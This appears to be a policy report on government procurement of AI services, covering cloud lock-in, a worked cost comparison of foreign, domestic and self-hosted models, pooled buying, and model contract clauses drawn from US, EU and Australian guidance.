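Britain's experience with cloud computing shows how a large customer can lose its leverage. An internal government paper warned that reliance on AWS and Microsoft could weaken future price negotiations, according to IT Brew's *Cloud lock-in could entrench AWS and Azure across UK government* (2024). Data Center Dynamics' *Vendor lock-in causes negotiation issues for UK govt* reported the paper's forecast that within a decade the public sector might be unable to negotiate favourable terms. The Next Web (2026) reported that the competition authority later found that both companies had "significant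 unilateral market power" and that customers rarely switched, but it accepted voluntary commitments instead of imposing binding rules. The authority may have had reasons other than the government's reliance on the two companies. There is no direct evidence yet that reliance has made a government overlook a breach of an AI safety term.

### Aims that support each other

The right to export data in a usable format helps with both price and sovereignty. In a 2011 survey cited by the European Commission, at least 40% of the 244 public authorities said that changing their system would cost too much because so many other systems depended on its data, and a quarter feared that their information would not transfer. A ministry that can move its documents, prompts and test results can invite rival bids and can leave if a foreign government interrupts the service.

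Export rights need not be expensive. The Chamber objected to requiring companies to export everything in a form that another system could rebuild, because this might reveal trade secrets. It accepted requiring them to provide at least one open or standard export route, which would meet most buyers' needs.

A ministry's own test questions also serve both safety and value for taxpayers, because the ministry can use them to detect a weakened safeguard and to identify a cheaper rival product that is good enough.

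Some dependence is still worth accepting. According to the British guidance *Managing technical lock-in in the cloud*, dependence can let teams deliver services faster and build simpler ones, but teams should weigh these benefits against the later cost.

### One ministry, three ways to buy

Suppose a ministry has 20,000 staff, whose time costs $60 an hour. It can choose between a discounted foreign service, the same model run by a domestic operator, and an open-weight model on its own machines. The foreign supplier charges $5 per million tokens, half its list price, and the domestic operator charges $7.50. These prices are assumptions, and the discount is based on OpenAI's offer to US agencies, which a ministry outside the US might not get.

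Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3. Buying and powering 64 chips would cost about $800,000 a year if they last four years and electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. This calculation uses estimates cited by Woodward and Rogoyski that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and draws 130 to 180 megawatts, or roughly $40,000 and 1.5 kilowatts per chip.

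The example assumes each set can process 600 billion tokens a year. The ministry keeps one spare set and employs ten engineers at $160,000 each. Its open-weight model is somewhat weaker, so staff spend extra time checking the answers.

| Yearly cost, $ million | Light use | Medium use | Heavy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per person per month | 1 million | 5 million | 20 million |
| Foreign service | 1.2 | 6.0 | 24.0 |
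| Domestic operator | 1.8 | 9.0 | 36.0 |
| Self-hosting: chips, power and engineers | 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.8 |
| Self-hosting: extra checking of 2, 10 or 40 minutes per person per month | 0.5 | 2.4 | 9.6 |

The ministry also has to put a price on two risks. One is a cut-off, which lasts 40 working days because the ministry needs that long to move to another supplier. The cut-off costs $4 million in total if staff are light users who lose five minutes a day, $12 million if they are medium users who lose 15, and $24 million if they are heavy users who lose 30. The domestic operator keeps its copy of the model running in half of cut-offs.

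The other risk is that a foreign authority obtains the data. With routine data, the harm would be negligible. With sensitive data, the ministry estimates a 1% chance each year of $200 million in harm, which averages $2 million a year. With very sensitive data, the same chance of $1 billion in harm averages $10 million a year. The domestic operator reduces this risk by three-quarters, and self-hosting removes it.

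| Use | Data | Yearly chance of a cut-off | Foreign service, $ million | Domestic operator, $ million | Self-hosted, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Routine | 5% | **1.4** | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Light | Routine | 50% | 3.2 | **2.8** | 3.7 |
| Light | Sensitive | 5% | 3.4 | **2.4** | 3.7 |
| Light | Very sensitive | 5% | 11.4 | 4.4 | **3.7** |
| Medium | Routine | 5% | 6.6 | 9.3 | **6.4** |
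| Heavy | Routine | 5% | 25.2 | 36.6 | **18.4** |

The foreign service is the cheapest choice for light use of routine data. The chance of a cut-off would have to exceed 30% a year before the domestic operator became cheaper. With medium use, the foreign service and self-hosting cost almost the same, so a cut-off chance of just over 3% a year is enough to make self-hosting cheaper.

The domestic operator is the better choice only when use is light, because its total premium rises with every token, while a foreign order for the ministry's files does the same harm however much staff use the model. A ministry that expects its use to grow should be wary of signing a long contract with a domestic operator based on first-year figures.

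Which option is cheaper for heavy use depends on how much weaker the open model is. If heavy users had to spend more than about 68 extra minutes a month checking its work, instead of 40, the foreign service would be cheaper again. The ministry can measure the extra checking time in a trial with rented chips before it buys any.

The buyer can also split requests between the two services. Suppose only a tenth of light users' requests contain sensitive data. If those go to the domestic operator and everything else goes to the foreign service, the yearly cost falls from $2.4 million to about $2 million. This works only if staff sort their requests correctly, and one careless upload of sensitive data could cost far more than this saves.

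Self-hosting does not remove every foreign risk either. In July 2026 there were reports that the US government was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Under such restrictions, a ministry using one of these models could keep its downloaded copy but might not get the next version.

### What gives a buyer bargaining power

Large buyers have more bargaining power, but even a government that spends heavily can account for a small share of the market. British public bodies spent more than £350 million on cloud hosting through one government marketplace in 2022–23. According to *Appendix K Public sector procurement*, from the UK competition authority's study of the cloud market, this may have been at least 5% of the relevant British revenue. No supplier would want to lose that much business, but public bodies have less bargaining power when they place hundreds of separate orders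 than when they negotiate together.

A credible alternative can add more to a buyer's bargaining power than its size does. In the example, the foreign supplier could charge a light-use ministry $14 per million tokens, nearly three times the current price, before self-hosting became cheaper. A medium-use ministry could refuse any increase. The domestic operator is a weaker alternative because it needs a licence from the same developer. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) adds that a government can depend on a single source of chips, energy or skilled staff, as well as software.

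A buyer has the most bargaining power before its staff depend on the tool. Suppliers entering a new country may also give better terms to a well-known customer, since other governments will ask who already uses the product. A ministry can also offer public data in exchange for better terms if the supplier cannot get the data elsewhere and the law allows the ministry to share it.

Power supply and land are becoming more valuable. In an American survey that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points in four months. Kenya is using its geothermal energy to attract data centres. The United Arab Emirates secured a framework with the United States for a five-gigawatt AI campus. In return, it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China.

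| Source of power | US federal government | Mid-sized country | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Millions of possible users | Perhaps a few hundred thousand | A few thousand |
| Alternatives | Several domestic frontier developers | Foreign developers, open-weight models and perhaps one domestic firm | Mostly what central price agreements offer |
| Reputation | Federal approval helps a supplier sell elsewhere | A national contract can open up a region | A successful pilot attracts some attention |
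| Data | Very large holdings, many of them secret | National health, tax and language records | Transport and housing records |
| Power and land | Federal sites and permits | Grid connections and subsidies | Planning permission |

The federal government can write its own terms and expect large suppliers to consider them. A mid-sized country can usually win changes on only a few points, so it should decide early which ones matter most. It may also have leverage outside AI. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, the world's leading maker of the machines that print advanced chips.

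A city with 3,000 staff has little chance of changing a frontier developer's contract, so it would do better to join an agreement that a larger body has negotiated. The city has more influence if the developer wants to build a data centre there. But it should judge the site on its effects on residents, and cheap chatbot licences would be a poor reason to approve it.

### Buying and investing together

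Smaller governments can gain some of these advantages by pooling their purchases. If five ministries like the one in the example shared a self-hosted model for light use, each would pay about $1.3 million a year, including the extra checking, instead of $3.7 million alone. Splitting the cost of the engineers and the spare chips would make the shared model slightly cheaper than the discounted foreign service.

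Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power alone can match American or Chinese AI, but that together they can keep a real choice. Huxiu's *拼不过中美，又不甘依附* (2026), a Chinese digest of the article, puts public purchasing in the EU at about €2 trillion a year. Governments could back binding promises to buy with a small part of this, which would help European AI firms raise money, much as early orders helped Airbus.

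Pooling also has drawbacks. The members have to agree on languages, security rules and who gets priority when the system is busy, and one failure can affect them all. A very large contract may exclude small firms and leave the winner without serious rivals at the next tender. According to the digest, the European cloud project Gaia-X shows that an association that sets standards cannot replace an organisation responsible for delivering a product. There does not yet seem to be a documented case of several countries jointly negotiating access to a frontier model, so any estimate of the discount from pooling would be a guess.

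Joint investment has gone further. On 2 December 2026, seven European countries and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative, a non-profit research laboratory. According to Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), it will start with more than €1 billion, including €800 million over five years from private partners such as AMD. The countries plan to provide 100 million hours of chip time a year. The laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

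That much chip time is equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in the United States, has about 550,000. Woodward and Rogoyski cite projections that training a single frontier model will cost $1 billion to $3 billion by late 2027, so the laboratory could not keep up with the leading developers by copying them. Its founders want it to pursue longer-term research instead. This may keep talented researchers in Europe, but it won't help a ministry negotiating next year, because it can't threaten to switch to a product that doesn't exist.

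Other joint projects are larger. Nineteen EU countries have backed an industrial AI project worth more than €10 billion (Krempl, *Europe’s billion-euro offensive*, 2026). The EU has also invited bids for seven "gigafactories", large computing centres for training AI (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). Governments could eventually run shared models there.

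*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed a more ambitious partnership in which the United States, its allies and companies would build frontier AI together. Members would get access to advanced chips in return for accepting common safety rules. Such a project could afford to compete at the frontier, but its smaller members would still depend on the United States.

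Governments have also begun to press for AI safety together. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Developers would have a stronger reason to accept testing if the same governments agreed to buy only from companies that do. That agreement would be hardest to keep if the company with the best model refused testing.

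## What terms should a public body ask for?

Once a public body knows which aims matter most to it, it has to turn them into contract terms. The United States, the European Union and Australia have published guidance or draft clauses for buying AI, and British public bodies can adapt the government's standard technology contracts. These texts cover data and testing well, but most have less on what happens when a discount ends, a model becomes unavailable or the supplier changes its rules.

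### What governments have published

The White House budget office's guidance, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22; Vought, 2025), lists what contracts should cover but mostly leaves the wording to agencies. It applies to most federal tenders issued since 30 September 2025 and to contracts extended since then, but not to national security systems.

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) provide full contract wording for AI that could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights, such as a system that helps decide who gets a benefit. A light version covers other AI, according to the Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses*.

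Australia published model clauses in March 2025. AGS, the government's legal service, warns in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) model clauses* (2025) that these do not make a complete contract. The Digital Transformation Agency also has a complete contract, the *AI CONTRACT Template (Cloud version)*. Pollock's *DTA exploring AI use in tender evaluations* (2025) reports that the agency released it in October 2025. The law firm Maddocks says the government plans to add more clauses.

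| | US memorandum | EU high-risk clauses | Australian template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Transparent pricing, preferably with no minimum spend | No extra fee for meeting the clauses | Optional price cap; yearly rises no higher than inflation |
| Ownership | The contract must state each side's rights | The buyer owns the datasets it supplies or pays for; no term on who owns the model | The buyer owns custom work unless it chooses otherwise |
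| Data | No training of public or commercial AI on non-public data without consent | Use only for the contract, unless the parties agree otherwise | Use only for the contract |
| Safety | Regular testing on data the supplier cannot see | Risk management, human oversight and a way to stop the system | A "circuit breaker" and immediate notice of incidents |
| Audit | Access for regular evaluation, for example every quarter | Once a year, and after a substantial change | Access to premises and records after reasonable notice |
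| Exit | Portable data and models; transfer of knowledge | Data in a common format, and the system's logs | Help with the move, normally for three months |

British guidance differs most from the Australian template on ownership, because it usually starts from the supplier owning new work, while the Australian template starts from the buyer owning it. The order form in the Insolvency Service's *Generative AI Productionising*, a published contract from August 2025, includes a useful instruction for buyers to start from the government's template and refuse a version the supplier has filled in unless they have checked it carefully.

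The EU clauses give the buyer the most access to the supplier's own data. On request, the supplier must hand over the latest version of the datasets it used to develop the system, including its own, unless the contract exempts them. The Australian template requires the supplier to hand over only the buyer's datasets. A small firm with a specialised tool might agree to the EU terms, but a frontier developer almost certainly would not, so a ministry buying a general chatbot should use the exemption.

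The three texts also differ on model changes. American agencies should consider asking for notice of new AI features. An EU supplier must repeat its own compliance checks after a substantial change. An Australian supplier needs the buyer's written approval for any change that departs from the agreed requirements, including those on the model's country of origin, its ownership and the location of data. Requiring approval gives the buyer the most control, but a reseller may be unable to keep the old model running if the buyer refuses a change.

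The rules also differ for consultants who use AI to write a report for a ministry that did not intend to buy AI. Australia's March clauses require them to get the ministry's approval, check the output and keep records. American agencies only have to consider whether to require disclosure.

### Terms for every deal

The tables below draw on these texts and on the problems buyers have had so far. In the model wording, "we" means the public body and "you" means the supplier. The figures are starting points for negotiation.

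| Term and purpose | Model wording | How to check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price cap: prevents a sudden rise after a discount | "After the discount ends, you will charge at most $7 per million tokens for this model or its replacement. You may raise this cap once a year, by no more than inflation." | Compare invoices with the contract | Refund, and a right to leave without charge |
| Data use: keeps public data out of other products | "You will use our data and usage records only to run, secure and bill for this service. You will not train models on them without our written consent." | Yearly signed statement; inspection of settings and deletion records | Deletion, and compensation with no upper limit |
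| Ownership: lets us reuse our work elsewhere | "We own our documents, prompts and test questions and, as far as the law allows, the answers." | Export them during the exit test | Handover within ten days; we withhold payment until then |
| Usage policy: prevents new restrictions without our consent | "The attached policy applies until we both sign a new one. You may block a serious new danger at once, but for no more than 14 days unless we agree." | Rerun a set of ordinary requests each month | Restored access, or a refund and a right to leave |
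| Model retirement: gives us time to test a replacement | "You will give us 60 days' notice before retiring a model, and access to its replacement for at least 30 of them." | Record notices and model versions | The old model stays for the missing days, or you pay for our extra work |
| Incidents: lets us limit the harm | "You will tell us within 72 hours if a security breach or serious system error may have affected us." | Compare notices with our logs and public reports | Repair plan within five days; a right to leave if you do not carry it out |
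| Tested exit plan: shows that we can leave | "Within three months, and then once a year, you will help us move our data and repeat 20 typical tasks on another system." | Carry out the move and time it | We withhold 5% of fees until it works |
| Publication: lets outsiders judge the deal | "We may publish this contract, including prices. You may ask us to black out trade secrets and security details, with reasons." | Look for it on the public register after 30 days | We publish without your consent |

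#### Price caps

An agency that uses two billion tokens a month at $5 per million, half the list price, pays $120,000 a year. If the supplier raises its list price by 20% and then ends the discount, the same use costs $288,000. With a cap of $7 per million tokens, it costs $168,000.

The cap has to cover replacement models, or the supplier could retire the capped model and offer only a more expensive one. Even then, the bill can rise if the replacement uses more tokens for the same work. The Australian template helps by requiring the supplier to warn the buyer when costs reach 80% of any agreed total.

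Under M-25-22, agencies can favour suppliers that charge everyone the same public price and do not use exclusive discounts to draw spending to one company. OneGov's government-only discounts do not fit this advice well, although its offers are public and the largest have no minimum spend.

Very cheap deals need their own remedies. If the parties to an Australian contract set no liability limit, each side's liability is limited to three times the total price. For a chatbot that costs $1 a year, the limit would be $3. That limit would apply to an ordinary service failure, but not to a breach of data or confidentiality terms. Withholding 5% of the fees would be equally ineffective, so the contract should specify a fixed sum.

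#### A usage policy that stays put

Under the Australian template, terms that users accept by clicking "I agree" have no effect. The buyer still promises to respect the agreed restrictions on using the cloud service, so the contract should include those restrictions in full rather than link to a page the supplier can edit. This matters when a developer's standard terms let it make changes on 30 days' notice, as Anthropic's did in August 2025.

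The 14-day exception in the model wording is a compromise. A developer that discovers its model can help make a weapon should be able to block requests for that help without waiting for a ministry's approval, but it should not be able to use the same power to permanently ban a use such as police work.

#### Practising the exit

M-25-22 has agencies work out the transfer with the supplier once they decide not to extend a contract. That is late to discover that the data won't load into another system. A rehearsal in the first three months is more useful:

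1. The agency exports its documents, prompts, settings and test questions.
2. Its staff load them into a rival service or an open-weight model.
3. They run the 20 tasks on both systems and compare errors and cost.
4. They record what failed and how long a full move would take.

Rehearsing a move to another supplier costs $7,200 if three people on $60 an hour spend a 40-hour week on it. A small office with one chatbot could do it in an afternoon. If the rehearsal shows that a full move would take five months, three months of help from the old supplier won't be enough, and the agency can ask for more while the supplier still wants its business.

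#### Publishing the contract

Australian agencies may publish signed contracts on AusTender, the government's procurement website. The EU clauses let a buyer publish the conclusions of its audits. M-25-22 protects only an agency's right to share test methods and results internally.

A right to publish stops the supplier from blocking publication but does not require a ministry to publish. Officials may prefer to keep an embarrassing contract private, so a law or the public auditor should set a deadline for publication. Prices matter most to other buyers, since a city that knows what a neighbouring city pays can use that figure to bargain. Suppliers will object that publishing prices makes it harder to offer one customer a special discount. They are probably right, though such discounts can also lead to lock-in.

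### Terms for sensitive data and critical services

These terms cost more because the supplier has to change how it runs the service. They are worth paying for when a leak or a failure could seriously harm people.

| Term and purpose | Model wording | How to check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location and deletion: limits who can obtain the data | "Our data, logs and backups stay in this country, and so does all processing. You delete each request within 24 hours." | Independent inspection of settings and logs | We may suspend use and leave without charge |
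| Control of versions: keeps out a worse model | "We may test each new version first. If it fails, we may keep the old one for six months." | Our private test questions | Lower fees until a version passes |
| Stop control: lets staff halt a harmful system | "Our staff can stop the system themselves at any time." | A drill twice a year | We withhold payment until it works |
| Yearly audit: finds problems that tests miss | "Once a year, our auditor may see your records and premises and interview your staff." | The auditor reports any refusal | A deadline to fix faults, after which you are in breach |
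| Fallback: keeps the service running | "If you withdraw the model, you will provide an agreed older one, as far as the law allows." | Switch to it once a year | You pay for a substitute |
| Flow-down: binds everyone who handles the data | "You will put these data terms into your contracts with every company that handles our data." | Read those terms before signing | We may claim from you for their failures |

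The stop control needs careful wording. Under the Australian clauses for off-the-shelf products, a supplier that learns of an AI incident or hazard must stop the system immediately. If the system sorts emergency calls, stopping it without warning could do more harm than the fault. Under the clauses for bespoke systems, a supplier that expects stopping to cause irreversible harm must contact the buyer at once to agree what to do. A hospital or emergency service should use the bespoke wording even for an off-the-shelf product.

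The fallback clause would help when a company withdraws one model, but it might not help against a government order that covers all of them.

Audit rights are useful only if the buyer can afford an audit. Under the EU clauses, the public body pays its auditor and pays the supplier a reasonable fee for its costs, but it owes the supplier nothing if the audit finds a breach. Under the Australian template, each side pays its own costs, and a supplier that has substantially overcharged also pays the auditor. The EU approach is fairer to a small supplier that has done nothing wrong.

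### Terms that only large buyers are likely to get

| Term and purpose | Model wording | How to check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best price: passes on later discounts | "If you charge a comparable public body less, you will charge us the same." | Yearly signed statement that an auditor can check | Refund from the date of the lower price |
| Continued use: protects against the loss of a supplier | "If you end the service, our chosen operator may run the current model for 12 months." | The operator runs its copy once a year | A fixed payment that covers the cost of moving |
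| Early testing: finds dangers before staff use a model | "Our testing body will have each major new model for 30 days before release." | Record the date of access | We may delay adoption at no cost |
| Direct promise: reaches the company that controls the model | "The developer will sign the terms on data, usage policy and model changes." | Check the signature before ordering | We may claim against the developer |

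A national purchasing agency has some chance of getting these terms, but a town council that insists on them will probably receive no bids. Continued use is the hardest term to get, because the operator needs a copy of the model's weights. A country that hosts the developer's data centres might get it, but most others should focus on the fallback.

### A shorter list for a memorandum

Publicity is the main remedy for a broken memorandum, so the terms should let outsiders see what the parties promised and did:

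- Publication: "We will publish this document and its annexes within 14 days of signing."
- End date: "It ends after two years unless we publish a renewal with reasons."
- Non-exclusivity: "Each of us may work with others. The company gets no preference in purchasing, grants or regulation."
- Progress report: "Every six months, the ministry will publish the projects we have started, the data we have shared, the staff we have exchanged and any contracts the company has since won from it."

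Google DeepMind's British memorandum has an end date, and Anthropic's Australian one rules out preferential treatment. The progress report would add the most, because a reader could check, without filing a freedom of information request, whether the promised work had happened and whether a partner had later become a supplier. If the parties miss two reports in a row, the memorandum should lapse.

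Any project that shares confidential data or builds a model still needs a separate binding agreement.

### Do buyers use and enforce model clauses?

There is little public evidence that governments use or enforce their model clauses. US federal agencies have to follow M-25-22, but the Australian clauses are optional, according to *New model clauses for AI and what they mean for procurement* (Dawson, Clarke and colleagues, 2025). The light version of the EU clauses is also voluntary, according to the Oregon State Bar's *A Resource Map EU Model Clauses for AI Procurement*. The European Commission describes its high-risk version as a working document that does not reflect its official position. No government seems to have published how many of its AI contracts contain the clauses, how many audits it has carried out or how often it has withheld payment.

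Users have also found the texts hard to apply. The procurement law scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells called the 2025 EU update "really minor" and complained in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that the official commentary does little to explain how to put the clauses into practice. Australian buyers and sellers asked for clearer guidance on pricing, AI provisions and the use of suppliers' own licence terms, according to *DMP2's Software and Cloud module updated to combat ambiguity, unclear guidance* (Pollock, 2026).

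The Australian template shows why buyers need to check template clauses before using them. It has separate clauses for off-the-shelf and bespoke systems, with instructions to delete the set the buyer does not need. But in version 1, the off-the-shelf clause that lets a buyer reject a new model and terminate the contract refers to clause numbers in the bespoke set. An agency that deleted the bespoke clauses without correcting those numbers could face a dispute over whether it had that right.

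M-25-22 required GSA to build an online collection of useful clauses and negotiated prices that only executive agencies can use. Publishing it with a yearly count of audits and penalties would cost little and show governments which terms suppliers accept and which ones buyers enforce.

### Do long lists shut out small suppliers?

The Australian template has 60 clauses and more than 170 pages. A large developer can give it to its legal department, but a firm with ten staff may have to pay an outside lawyer before it knows whether it will win a contract. Suppliers normally get no extra fee for the work the EU clauses require, so they have to include the cost in their bids. This matters most on small contracts.

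There are two replies to this objection. Dawson and her colleagues expect other customers to follow the Australian clauses at least in part, so a small firm may be able to reuse the work it does for one government contract. Some of the terms also help small firms directly. If a ministry can export its data and publishes what it pays, a newcomer can prepare a rival offer. Without those terms, the current supplier has an advantage unrelated to the quality of its product.

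These replies are a stronger case for including the eight terms in every deal than for using a 170-page contract. The terms would fit on two or three pages. For a small, low-risk purchase, a ministry could add them to a short standard contract and leave out the yearly audit. If it does need an audit or a full exit rehearsal, it could pay for each one separately. Small firms would not have to guess the cost, and the ministry would learn what each protection costs.
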